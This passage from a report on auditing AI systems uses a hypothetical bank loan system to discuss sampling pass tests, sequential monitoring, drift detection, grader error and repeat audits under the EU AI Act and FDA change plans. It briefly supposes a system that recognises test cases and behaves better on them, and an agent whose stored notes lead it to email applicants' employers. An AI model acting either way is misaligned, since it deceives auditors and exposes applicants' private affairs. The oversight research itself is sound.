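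The most ambitious of these projects is EMERALD, an EU-funded effort to certify the security of cloud services continuously. *EMERALD* (Banse, Fanta and colleagues, 2025) describes separate programs that extract evidence from a service's infrastructure, source code, policy documents and data. One check, for example, tests every five minutes whether the service encrypts its connections with a recent enough protocol. The software links all the evidence in one graph, compares it with the requirements, and updates the certificate's status when it finds a deviation. To protect the evidence, the designers record signed hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite. They had built a version in which the hashes pass through the central evidence store, and were still testing one in which each extraction program sends its own. The second would be safer because it leaves less opportunity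 to alter evidence before its hash is recorded.

EMERALD planned four pilots, one of them in finance. Fraunhofer AISEC, the German research institute that helped to develop it, says the pilots simulate real applications. *Evidence Management for Continuous Certification as a Service in the Cloud*, the project's official report on CORDIS, the EU's research site, covers the period to April 2025, when the partners were combining the components and still preparing the pilots. The project was due to end in October 2026, and the public deliverables on CORDIS include a plan for validating the pilots but no results from them.

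### What each kind of access can support

People usually divide auditors' access to AI models into three levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British security think tank RUSI, uses the same levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds fuller documentation and some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the development records.

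These steps measure how far an outsider can see into the model. Brundage and colleagues list many other sources, including system logs, board minutes, signed statements from managers, user complaints and interviews with staff. For the loan system, the main kinds of access would support different claims:

| Access | Claim it can support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | Two test applications that differ only in postcode get the same answer | How often it errs on real applicants |
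| Logs and original documents | Fewer than 5 per cent of real decisions were wrong | Applications that never reached the log |
| Internal documents | The bank knew of a weakness and approved a remedy | Whether staff carried out the remedy |
| Model weights | The scoring model gives no weight to postcode | What staff do with the score |
| Staff interviews | Reviewers have 40 seconds per case, not the ten minutes in the policy | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |

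An auditor with all of the weights of a bank's language model but no logs could not calculate an error rate, so deeper access to the model isn't always better. RUSI's steps suit the most advanced general-purpose models, where evaluators often want to know what a model could do if misused, whereas an auditor of the loan system mostly wants to know what it has already done. Weights are more useful for finding causes. Hurel and colleagues cite Stephen Casper and others, who argue that explanations based only on inputs and outputs can misidentify causes.

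The wording of an audit's conclusion should reflect how much access the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues would let an auditor who had a few weeks of querying and limited documents say that the tests found no evidence of a problem. With months of log samples, internal records and interviews, auditors can also discover that a company selected favourable test results or ignored its own policy. Even then, they can miss problems in areas they did not sample or that the company is determined to hide.

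### Privacy, trade secrets and security

One objection to giving auditors access is that applicants gave the bank their tax returns only to get a loan. Sampling meets much of this objection, because an audit of 400 cases out of 20,000 exposes 2 per cent of the files, and the bank can remove the names first. The bank should send the auditor the hash chain before the auditor draws the serial numbers. Otherwise, it could correct the awkward files once it knew which ones were in the sample. Limiting how long auditors keep the data also helps, and Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts require evaluators to destroy it afterwards.

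Trade secrets are a bigger problem for the model's supplier, whose weights may be its most valuable property. To protect them, Brundage and colleagues recommend a "clean room" like those used by companies considering a merger. A small team works in a physical or digital space from which nothing leaves without permission, and its members take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Auditors would also sign confidentiality agreements and face penalties for leaks. Outsiders could not see the evidence behind the auditor's conclusion, however, so they would need good reason to trust the auditor. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

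Past incidents support the security objection. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. In 2025 attackers stole a third-party chatbot's login tokens and used them to take large amounts of customer data from companies that had connected the chatbot to Salesforce. Attackers could exploit an auditor's account in a similar way.

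Hurel and colleagues rate such risks for each type of access. Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest, but even querying carries a moderate risk of theft, because a competitor can train a copy on enough of the model's answers. They recommend hardware security keys, minimal permissions and accounts that expire automatically. The ratings, which they call indicative, come from published research and three workshops, in a project that consulted 39 experts. Google, which builds such models, supported the work. The ratings cover the risks to a developer who grants access but not the ways a developer could mislead an evaluator, although Hurel and colleagues do warn that restricted access limits what evaluators can find. The study did not cover narrow applications such as loan systems, but its precautions against stolen accounts apply equally to a bank.

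Encrypted computation could answer all three objections. In one version, the auditor's tests are run on the supplier's model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. Only the result leaves the enclave, so the supplier never sees the tests and the auditor never sees the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues report that the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in production use. Brundage and colleagues also do not expect tamper-evident logging across a developer's whole infrastructure before late 2027, and then only with significant early investment.

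Automated evidence has advanced furthest in cloud security. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) reports that EMERALD's predecessors showed continuous certification is feasible, but that researchers have paid little attention to deriving the metrics systematically. *Automating the RMF* (2025) is a participant's account of the first phase of FedRAMP 20x, a US government pilot that automates much of the evidence for approving cloud services. It advises companies to build evidence collection into how they develop and release software.

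But most of these checks involve a setting that a machine can interpret unaided, such as the version of an encryption protocol. The electrician's case needs two people to read a tax return. If each person spends half an hour per case, 400 such cases take 400 hours, or about half of one loan officer's working time over the six months of the claim, and better logging does little to reduce that.

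## How many cases to check and when to raise an alarm

A sample of fewer than 400 cases would take less of the loan officers' time, but the auditor would pass more bad systems or fail more good ones. She also has to keep watching the system after it passes, and a test designed for a single use gives misleading results if she repeats it every month.

### The pass test

Suppose the bank claims a failure rate below 5 per cent. The auditor draws 400 decisions at random, and the loan officers find 20 failures, exactly 5 per cent. One fewer failure would have brought the sample rate below 5 per cent, but the system needed nine fewer to pass, because the test must allow for sampling error.

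A random sample can contain fewer failures than the true failure rate would suggest. If the true rate is exactly 5 per cent, 400 random cases will contain 20 failures or fewer about 56 per cent of the time, so a pass mark of 20 would let through more than half of the systems that are right on the limit. The bank's claim allows only a 2.5 per cent chance of false certification. At a true rate of 5 per cent, a sample contains 11 failures or fewer 1.9 per cent of the time, and 12 or fewer 3.6 per cent of the time, so the auditor can accept at most 11.

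deVadoss gets the same number from the exact binomial upper bound. After $k$ failures in $n$ cases, this is the true failure rate $U$ at which a result this good would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = 0.025$$

The system passes if $U$ is at most 5 per cent. "Exact" means the auditor uses the binomial probabilities themselves rather than a bell-curve approximation, which works poorly when there are few failures.

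| Failures in 400 cases | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.9% | Pass |
| 11 | 2.75% | 4.9% | Pass |
| 12 | 3% | 5.2% | Fail |
| 20 | 5% | 7.6% | Fail |

This test often fails good systems. With three in ten applicants self-employed, the loan system's true failure rate is 2.5 per cent, half the limit, yet it would fail the test about 30 per cent of the time. With 800 cases the auditor could accept 27 failures, and the same system would pass about 95 per cent of the time. Applicants get roughly the same protection from either sample, since the chance of false certification stays below 2.5 per cent. The extra 400 hours of checking mainly reduce the bank's risk of failing by chance, which is a fair argument for letting the bank choose the sample size and pay for it.

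The 2.5 per cent limits the chance that a bad system passes. It does not limit the chance that a system that has passed is bad, since if every system that banks submitted were bad, every system that passed would be bad too. The limit also covers only one attempt, so a bad system that fails gets another chance to pass if the bank draws a new sample. The calculation assumes that the auditor drew the cases at random from real applications, that the system cannot recognise test cases and behave better on them, and that the officers' verdicts are right.

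### Why an ordinary test misleads when repeated

After the system passes, the auditor could run an ordinary statistical test every month, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time. Over two years of independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71$$

So a system that never got worse would still have a 71 per cent chance of setting off an alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any fixed-sample test repeated without end will eventually raise a false alarm.

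In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a standard test after every new observation, as many companies do, on streams from two datasets of human-rated texts. When nothing in the streams had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of those from one dataset and 67 per cent of those from the other. When Li introduced a change, some alarms came before it.

The auditor could divide the 5 per cent among the 24 tests, giving each about 0.2 per cent. The total then stays within 5 per cent, but each test needs much stronger evidence, and she has to decide in advance how many tests she will run. After two years she has none of the 5 per cent left for further tests, even if the bank still runs the system.

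### A score that stays valid at every look

A sequential test avoids this by keeping one running score. Suppose the auditor wants to distinguish a failure rate of 5 per cent or less from a rate of 20 per cent. A failure is four times as likely at 20 per cent as at 5 per cent, so each failure multiplies the score by 4. A success is slightly less likely, so each success multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.842. The score starts at 1, and after $f$ failures in $n$ cases it is

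$$S_n = 4^{f} \times 0.842^{\,n-f}$$

The auditor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. Three failures in the first nine cases bring the score to about 22.8. If the third failure comes at the tenth case, the score is only 19.2, so the auditor keeps checking.

If the true failure rate is 5 per cent or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many cases the auditor checks and however often she looks. A bet shows why. Imagine 1,000 banks whose systems fail exactly 5 per cent of the time, and at each bank a gambler who starts with €1 and whose money follows the score. The average multiplier per case is

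$$0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 0.842 = 1$$

so the game is fair. Each gambler stops on reaching €20. Nobody can make a fair game profitable by choosing when to stop, so the gamblers still have €1 each on average, or €1,000 between them, and at most 50 of them can have €20. At failure rates below 5 per cent the game is worse than fair, and even fewer get there. The bound holds at every look because it counts everyone who reaches €20 at any time.

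This result is known as Ville's inequality, from a 1939 book. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI systems and lets the gambler change the size of the bet. The only restriction is that each bet may depend on earlier cases but not on the one about to be checked. In a simulation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), a score of this kind was monitored throughout runs of 500 observations and raised false alarms in 4.2 per cent of them.

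How quickly the alarm sounds depends on the true rate. At 20 per cent, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

$$0.2 \ln 4 + 0.8 \ln 0.842 \approx 0.14$$

per case. It has to reach $\ln 20$, about 3.0, which takes roughly 21 cases, or a few more because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. If the officers check 15 cases a week, about the same pace as 400 in six months, the bank will know within two weeks.

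At 8 per cent the same sum comes to about −0.05, so the score tends to fall even though the failure rate is well above the limit. The score tends to fall at any failure rate below about 11 per cent. A run of failures may still set off the alarm by chance, but an auditor who uses this test alone will usually miss an 8 per cent failure rate, because she tuned the test to a much higher one.

### Mixing several alternatives

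To fix this, the auditor splits the opening stake equally among three scores, which compare 5 per cent with 8, 12 and 20 per cent respectively, and adds the results. A mixture of fair bets is itself a fair bet, so the alarm level stays at 20 and the bound on false alarms still holds.

The mixture is somewhat slower than a test tuned to the true rate. The 20 per cent score now has to grow to 60 to set off the alarm alone, which takes about 29 cases instead of 21. At a true rate of 8 per cent, the mixture takes roughly 510 cases, compared with 370 for a test tuned to 8 per cent alone. I would accept the delay for the loan system, since nobody knows in advance how badly it will fail. But at 15 cases a week, 510 cases take about eight months, which is longer than the claim lasts. To detect small deteriorations in time, the bank has to check more cases each week.

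deVadoss simulated a mixture monitor on 2,000 streams of 2,000 cases each, with a failure rate that rose from 2 per cent halfway through. When it rose to 20 per cent, the monitor raised an alarm in every stream, after 55 cases on average. When it rose to 8 per cent, the monitor caught the change in only 45 per cent of the streams, with an average delay of 490 cases. The simulation left out grading errors and late feedback.

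A long good period also delays the alarm. While the loan system fails at 2.5 per cent, the simple score keeps shrinking, and after 200 cases it is close to zero. If the failure rate then jumped to 20 per cent, the score would take about 210 cases to reach the alarm level, ten times as many as from a fresh start.

The auditor can avoid this by starting a new score at every case and adding up all the running scores, but this changes the guarantee. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring AI systems in use, proves that with such a sum the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least as large as the alarm level. For an auditor who checks about 800 cases a year, a level of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 cases, or less than a fortnight, before a false alarm. An auditor who can tolerate one false alarm a year should set the level at 800. A jump to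 20 per cent would then take around 50 cases to detect, however well the system had worked before.

### When the guarantee does not hold

The bound on false alarms holds only if each sampled case has at most a 5 per cent chance of failing, given everything that came before. But failures often come in clusters. If a large employer changes its payslip format, the loan system may misread every payslip from that company for two weeks, until it is fixed. The failure rate over six months could still average 3 per cent, but the score might well have reached 20 during those two weeks and raised an alarm. The alarm would correctly signal a high failure rate in that fortnight, but it would be false if taken to mean that the six-month average was above 5 per cent. The bank should decide beforehand which of these two rates it wants to monitor.

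*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that, on real streams of forecasts, detectors with a formal limit on false alarms went off in all 135 runs, at every alarm level tested. Switching to another detector did not help, because the streams did not meet the assumptions behind the limit. The paper recommends reporting how often an alarm goes off on clean data alongside any theoretical guarantee. For the bank, this would mean running the alarm on a past period that officers have checked thoroughly and found sound. If it goes off repeatedly there, the auditor should not rely on the 5 per cent limit.

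### Small groups

Suppose 1 per cent of the bank's applicants are sailors with foreign contracts. The system gets 15 per cent of their applications wrong and 2 per cent of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is then

$$0.99 \times 2\% + 0.01 \times 15\% = 2.13\%$$

deVadoss calculated what happens to a group of this size with these failure rates. An audit of 400 cases passes the system with probability 0.849, although it fails the group at three times the permitted rate. Such a sample contains about four sailors, and more often than not it contains none whose application the system got wrong. A larger audit makes things worse. With 1,600 cases the system is almost certain to pass, because the auditor has stronger evidence that the average is fine, and the average is all she is testing.

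Testing the sailors separately takes far more cases than most people would expect. Even with no failures at all, an auditor needs 72 cases from a group before the upper bound drops below 5 per cent. To give a group with a true rate of 2 per cent an 80 per cent chance of passing, deVadoss finds that she needs 312. If she draws cases at random from all applications and only one in a hundred is a sailor's, she has to check about 31,200:

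| Group's share of applications | Cases in total to get 312 from the group |
|---|---|
| 1% | 31,200 |
| 5% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 1,560 |

These are calculations from assumed failure rates, not field results. For the loan system, they would mean checking more than three quarters of a year's 40,000 applications. At an hour of staff time each, the checks would take 31,200 hours, while loan officers could decide all the applications themselves in 20,000 hours.

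The bank can avoid most of this work if it can tell who belongs to the group, because it can then draw 312 sailors' applications directly. But a six-month claim covers only about 200 applications from sailors, so even checking every one would fall short of 312, though it would show how the system had treated those 200 people. To get more cases, several banks that used an identical configuration could pool theirs. Direct sampling is harder for groups defined by ethnicity or disability, because the bank may not hold that information or may not be allowed to use it.

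The problem persists after the pass test. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that averages can hide worse performance for particular groups of patients. Li tested this by lowering quality in only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline, even when an expensive AI grader checked 30 per cent of the items, but one that scored each topic separately did. Farran likewise found that detection took much longer when a change affected only part of the data. Monitoring should therefore keep a separate score for each group about which a specific claim is made.

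### Changed applicants and worse decisions

Input drift is a change in the cases that reach the system. It can happen independently of changes in the quality of the system's decisions, but many companies treat it as a sign of quality because they can measure it without grading any decisions. The rise in self-employed applicants, for example, pushed the population stability index over its limit but left the system's overall failure rate at half of what the bank's claim now allows. Conversely, if the supplier releases a language model that misreads tax returns, decisions get worse although the applicants are the same as before. An index computed from the applicants' details at the point of application would not change.

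Drift measures also raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public income dataset, drawing each day's cases from the same source so there was no real drift. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 it did so on about 12 days, and with 300 or more on none. The bank receives roughly 150 applications per working day, so it should calculate the index weekly. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30 on average, whatever the number of cases. This was a small study of one dataset, but it used the same index and limit, 0.20, as ETSI's example.

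*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a useful example of drift monitoring at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider. Clalit used a model to predict which chronic patients were likely to be hospitalized, so that nurses could follow them up. In mid-2023, its monitoring detected a shift in one input, the result of a blood test. That input carried little weight in the model, but if it had carried more, the shift could have changed patients' scores and so their place in the queue for a nurse.

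Prinster and colleagues try to separate harmless drift from harmful change automatically by running two scores side by side. One tracks only the inputs. The other tracks how far the model's predictions miss, after giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current ones. If only the first score rises, the mix of cases has changed but the model still predicts well. If only the second rises, the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. If both rise, the new cases are probably too unlike the old ones for the model to handle. But the method needs true outcomes, which the bank gets late or never.

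*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with this kind of delay, argues that harmless shifts should not trigger costly action. When the bank's applicant pool drifts, officers should therefore check more cases from the part that has changed. Only the officers' findings, not the drift itself, should count against the claim.

### How long detection takes on real data

Several recent studies, including Prinster's and Li's, have tested sequential monitors on real records. In most of them, the researchers introduced a change themselves so that they knew when it began. In another of these studies, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues monitored a language model that answered questions from medical exams and other tests, and gave it harder questions from a certain point on.

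| Study | Records | Change introduced | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prinster and colleagues | Medical spending, bicycle hire, superconductors | Link between inputs and outcomes | 115 to 190 cases on average; 475 to 813 with an older method |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test questions | Harder questions | About 220 steps after the error limit was crossed; 250 without AI-made labels |
| Li | Human-rated chatbot answers and summaries | New version of the AI grader | Median of 498 items for answers, 555 for summaries |

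The delays are not directly comparable, because the changes differed in size and the studies used different false-alarm rates. Each step in Zhang's study also supplied one question with a human-verified answer and 15 without. Still, the delays suggest that a monitor needs a hundred or more graded cases to detect a moderate change. At 15 cases a week, the bank would need almost seven weeks to reach a hundred.

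*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026), the study closest to lending, uses changes that occurred naturally. It follows models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early, using records of 1.3 million loans from 1999 to 2025. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance and the models predict too few early repayments. A simple adjustment to the overall level of the predictions can correct this. The problem is more serious if the models also get worse at identifying which borrowers will repay early.

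Xu separates the two by taking the number of early repayments in each month as given and testing only whether they came from the loans that the model had scored as likely to be repaid early. If the model predicted 200 early repayments and 300 borrowers repaid early, this score depends only on which 300 borrowers they were. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 20 again keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5 per cent, provided the statistical model behind the score is right.

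For the final test, Xu monitored two models from January 2016 to August 2025. One was retrained every January and the other was left unchanged from 2015. The monitor for the overall level raised its first alarm in January 2018 for both models. The score that tracks which loans were repaid early never reached 20 for either model. A more sensitive rule looks for any change in the link between predictions and early repayment, instead of a fall below a fixed limit. It signalled a deterioration in the unchanged model in April 2018 and an improvement in the retrained model in August 2019.

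Nobody knows when the true changes happened, so we can't calculate the detection delays from these dates. Xu estimated them using simulated portfolios of 4,000 loans. A version of the score that restarts every month detected a large loss of predictive power in 99 per cent of the runs, but with a median delay of 45 months. A rival method took 16 months, but it also raised an alarm in 81 per cent of the runs in which only the overall level had changed. I find a 45-month delay hard to reconcile with a claim that expires after six months.

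### When the graders are wrong

All of these calculations treat the loan officers' verdicts as correct. Suppose instead that the officers wrongly mark 1 per cent of good decisions as failures and overlook 10 per cent of the real ones. At a true failure rate of 2.5 per cent, they will report about 3.2 per cent:

$$0.025 \times 0.9 + 0.975 \times 0.01 \approx 3.2\%$$

The system's chance of passing the 400-case test then falls from 70 to 36 per cent. Most of the drop comes from the 1 per cent of good decisions that are misjudged, because good decisions far outnumber bad ones.

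Overlooked failures have the opposite effect, making a system with too many failures more likely to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 6 per cent should pass about once in 500 attempts. If the officers miss 40 per cent of its failures, they will report a rate of 3.6 per cent, and the system will pass more than one time in five. Having two officers decide each case independently helps, but much less when both make the same mistake, such as reading the same wrong line of a tax return. The language model may well have made that mistake too.

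The auditor can measure these errors by mixing in files whose correct answer she has established by other means, such as confirming the income with the tax office. If $a$ is the share of good decisions that officers wrongly mark as failures and $b$ is the share of failures they overlook, then

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With the first set of figures, this correction turns 3.2 per cent back into 2.5. The simple pass mark of eleven no longer applies, and the correction is itself uncertain because the auditor has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from a limited number of planted files.

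An AI grader could check every application, which would solve the shortage of cases if people could trust it. Zhang and colleagues combine many AI verdicts with a small number of human ones. In a loan version of their method, an AI grader might fail 4 per cent of 4,000 decisions. The AI grader and loan officers both check another 400, of which the grader fails 4.5 per cent and the officers 3 per cent. The grader is therefore 1.5 points too strict, so the estimated failure rate falls from 4 to 2.5 per cent. This correction removes the average bias even if the grader is poor, but a poor grader saves little time. In their experiment, the alarm came after about 450 steps with the best AI grader and 509 with the weakest.

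AI graders can also change without notice, since they usually run on a supplier's computers. If the reported failure rate rises, the cause may be the loan system or the grader. To tell which, Li has the AI grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of cases that people have already graded. The cases and the human verdicts never change, so if the grader's marks drift from those verdicts, the grader must have changed.

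When Li replaced the grader with a newer and slightly more lenient model, this check detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed the change to the monitored system. But with only 50 fixed cases, and one re-marked after every 20 new items, the monitor wrongly attributed an artificial change in the grader to the system in 48 of 60 runs. That never happened on the same dataset with 200 fixed cases and one re-marked after every five items.

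For the bank, this would mean keeping about 200 applications that officers have decided with particular care and running a few of them through the AI grader every day. The bank would need to replace the set whenever its lending policy changes, because the old decisions would then be wrong and an accurate grader would seem to have drifted.

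## When an audit must be repeated

A 400-case audit takes about 400 hours of the loan officers' time, so the bank can't run one after every change. It also can't rely on a single audit for years, because the software, the applicants and the staff all change, at different speeds.

### Three timetables

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a system about as often as it changes. Slow matters such as governance, safety culture and incident response get a deep review once or twice a year. A release, a training run or a serious incident prompts a review of its own. Software continuously watches whatever changes fastest, such as settings, drift and users' behaviour, and raises an alert when the system leaves its certified limits. They wrote for companies that build the most advanced models, but the scheme also fits the loan system:

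| Part of the loan system | Timetable | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lending policy, staffing, authority to switch the system off | Every six or twelve months | These change rarely, and assessing them takes interviews and reading |
| Scoring model, prompt, connected databases | Whenever the bank changes one | Each change is a deliberate act with a date |
| Language model | At each release, plus a daily check | The supplier may change it without telling the bank |
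| Complaints | When several describe the same fault | Sampling may have missed the fault |
| Mix of applicants | Weekly, by software | It changes without anyone deciding to change it |
| Failure rate | After each of the 15 cases graded every week | It can rise for reasons nobody foresaw |
| Reviewers' time per case | Daily, by software | The policy can stay at ten minutes while practice slips to forty seconds |

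A review triggered by an event happens only if somebody notices the event. The ten test documents that the bank sends its supplier every day help people notice. Brundage and colleagues add that the timetable should depend on how much harm a change could do. The authority to switch the system off hardly ever changes, but the consequences would be serious if it failed, so reviewing it twice a year is better than once.

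ETSI's triggers for an assessment are either planned, such as a weekly check or a system update, or reactive, such as drift, worse performance or a security anomaly. Every deployment of a new model also triggers an assessment. Each requirement has its own interval. ETSI's two examples are a week for leaks of personal data and a day for drift, but it sets no upper limit. The procedure has little equivalent to the yearly governance review, because ETSI leaves broader processes to the organisation's quality management system. A bank that followed only ETSI's procedure might check its mix of applicants every day but never check whether its reviewers feel free to overrule the system.

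### How a conclusion expires

Software can end the bank's conformance claim automatically only if someone has recorded what the claim depends on. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list its conditions, such as the model version and safety settings, and to define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would be downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it.

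*R-BED* has a more detailed scheme. For each piece of evidence, the organisation records the claim it supports, the configuration and conditions of the test, the date, the owner, the uncertainty, a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. It also lists the components on which the evidence depends. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on the size of the change and the strength of the dependency:

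| Size of the change | Evidence depends critically on the component | Component is relevant | Component is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Evidence becomes invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the system can keep its existing authorisation until a deadline, but nobody may base a new decision on the evidence until the test is rerun. If the supplier releases a major new version of the language model, the 400-case audit becomes invalid because it depends critically on that model. A test showing that the scoring model ignores postcodes hardly depends on the language model, so a review is enough.

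If a record lists no dependencies, every change larger than a patch requires a retest, so the bank gains nothing by leaving the list empty. An authorisation also can't outlast the evidence behind it. These rules are sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether they lead to better decisions.

ETSI describes a "living certificate", which a certification body's software renews or revokes as evidence arrives. The provider is responsible for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the decision rules correctly. In ETSI's drift example, the index exceeds its limit for three days in a row. The status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)" on 7 August, and the company has until 15 August to retrain the model. The example does not specify whether the client should keep using the forecasts in the meantime. A bank would need to know this, since it decides almost 900 applications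 in eight days.

A living certificate should also lapse when the evidence stops arriving. Otherwise a provider could keep its certificate by switching off the monitor.

deVadoss compares expiry to the American airworthiness certificate, which remains valid only while the aircraft is maintained according to the rules. If regulation required a conformance record, running a system past its expiry would itself breach a duty. A court would then have a fixed standard and would not need to ask whether the bank had behaved reasonably.

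### Substantial modification

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

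Using the loan system to decide mortgage applications as well would change its intended purpose. A new language model that misreads more tax returns could affect compliance, so it would probably require a repeat audit unless the provider had planned for it. Retraining the scoring model every January would not require one if the provider had set out the data, the method and the pass mark beforehand. Ferrario reasons similarly about the hospital that sorts emergency patients. He thinks the new fairness constraints and explanations create a different system unless the provider specified them in advance.

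Material change covers more than the Act's trigger for reassessment. The rise in the share of self-employed applicants would not require reassessment under the Act because nobody modified the system, so the bank would have to rely on monitoring.

The Act also sets no figure for how large an effect on compliance must be before a change counts as substantial. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, whereas people in AI have not agreed on what should trigger recertification. For credit scoring, the provider does its own conformity assessment, so it also initially judges whether its own change was substantial. Certificates from outside assessment bodies expire after four or five years at most, but self-assessments have no set expiry date.

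Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A bank that rewrites the prompt of a system it bought could therefore become responsible for the whole conformity assessment.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same exemption, set out in its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan for changes to a device together with the application to sell it. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

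A version that the FDA (2024) issued under the same title sets out the three parts of a plan. The first describes the specific changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, including how it will manage data and retrain the model. The third weighs their benefits and risks. For the loan system, a plan might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Part | Content |
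|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain the scoring model every January on the last three years of loans; keep the same inputs |
| Method | Draw 400 new cases; accept at most 11 failures; otherwise restore the old model |
| Impact | The new model may refuse more people with short credit histories; test them separately |

According to FDA slides, the device must be safe and effective even if the manufacturer never makes any of the planned changes. A company therefore can't get a weak product approved by promising to improve it. RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the manufacturer must go back to the agency to change the plan itself.

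An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable image of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change plan in its 2021 action plan on AI devices. The 2024 guidance also describes six hypothetical cases, including software for assessing skin lesions and for adjusting ventilators.

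*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, May 2026) reported that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using change plans. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity". One reason may be that a manufacturer has to know well in advance what it will want to change.

The main difference from the European exemption is that the FDA examines the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its own. Such a provider could write a plan as vague as "periodic improvements to the model", which would cover almost anything. Supervisors should at least see the plan before the provider relies on it.

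### Systems that keep changing

Both exemptions work best when changes come in separate, predictable steps. Suppose the scoring model learned from new repayments every night. A 400-case audit of each version would take 146,000 hours a year, about seven times the work of deciding every application by hand. The auditor would have to approve the updating method instead, with limits on how far the model may differ from the version she examined. But these limits wouldn't correct a fault already in that version. The model would learn only from people who received loans, so the updates might never correct its errors about people who were refused.

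Deciding when to repeat an audit is even harder for agents, which are AI systems that plan their own steps and choose which tools to use. Suppose the bank lets an agent search company registers, query a second credit bureau and email applicants' employers. In the first month, the agent confirms most incomes from tax returns. By the third, its stored notes about unclear returns lead it to email employers instead, and some managers learn that their employees are seeking a loan. The model, prompt and list of tools haven't changed. The configuration digest will therefore stay the same unless it includes the stored notes, which would make it change with almost every case.

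*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) asks when an agent's changes go beyond adaptation the provider anticipated and become a substantial modification. It concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. This is a legal analysis, not a court ruling, and it leaves room for agents whose changes a provider can trace. The paper advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents.

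*R-BED* would fix in advance which tools an agent may use, which actions need a person's approval, and how far it may delegate. Auditors would then test whole sequences of actions against those limits. For the bank, contacting an employer could require approval, and removing that requirement would be a material change. The evidence would still be modest, since 60 test sequences without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 6 per cent. The limits also control only what the agent may do, so the weekly sample is still needed to measure how often it decides wrongly.

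### The error allowance over repeated audits

Each new audit gives a bad system another chance to pass. deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 certifications, each based on 400 cases. For the bank, one sequence would cover twelve years of six-month claims, or two years if it changed something every month. At each certification, the system had a 70 per cent chance of being acceptable, with a failure rate of 2 per cent. Otherwise, in the borderline version of the simulation, its failure rate was exactly 5 per cent and it should not have passed.

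One way to limit false certification is to halve the allowance at each audit. The total then stays below 5 per cent however long the sequence runs:

$$2.5\% + 1.25\% + 0.625\% + \dots < 5\%$$

The method from the single audit gives the pass marks:

| Audit | Allowed chance of false certification | Most failures accepted in 400 | Chance that an acceptable system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 11 | 89% |
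| 5th | 0.16% | 7 | 45% |
| 10th | 0.005% | 4 | 10% |
| 15th | 0.00015% | 2 | 1% |

By the tenth audit, a system that is as good as ever will almost certainly fail. With 1,600 cases, it would still pass about 99 per cent of the time, but the bank would have to pay for four times as much checking.

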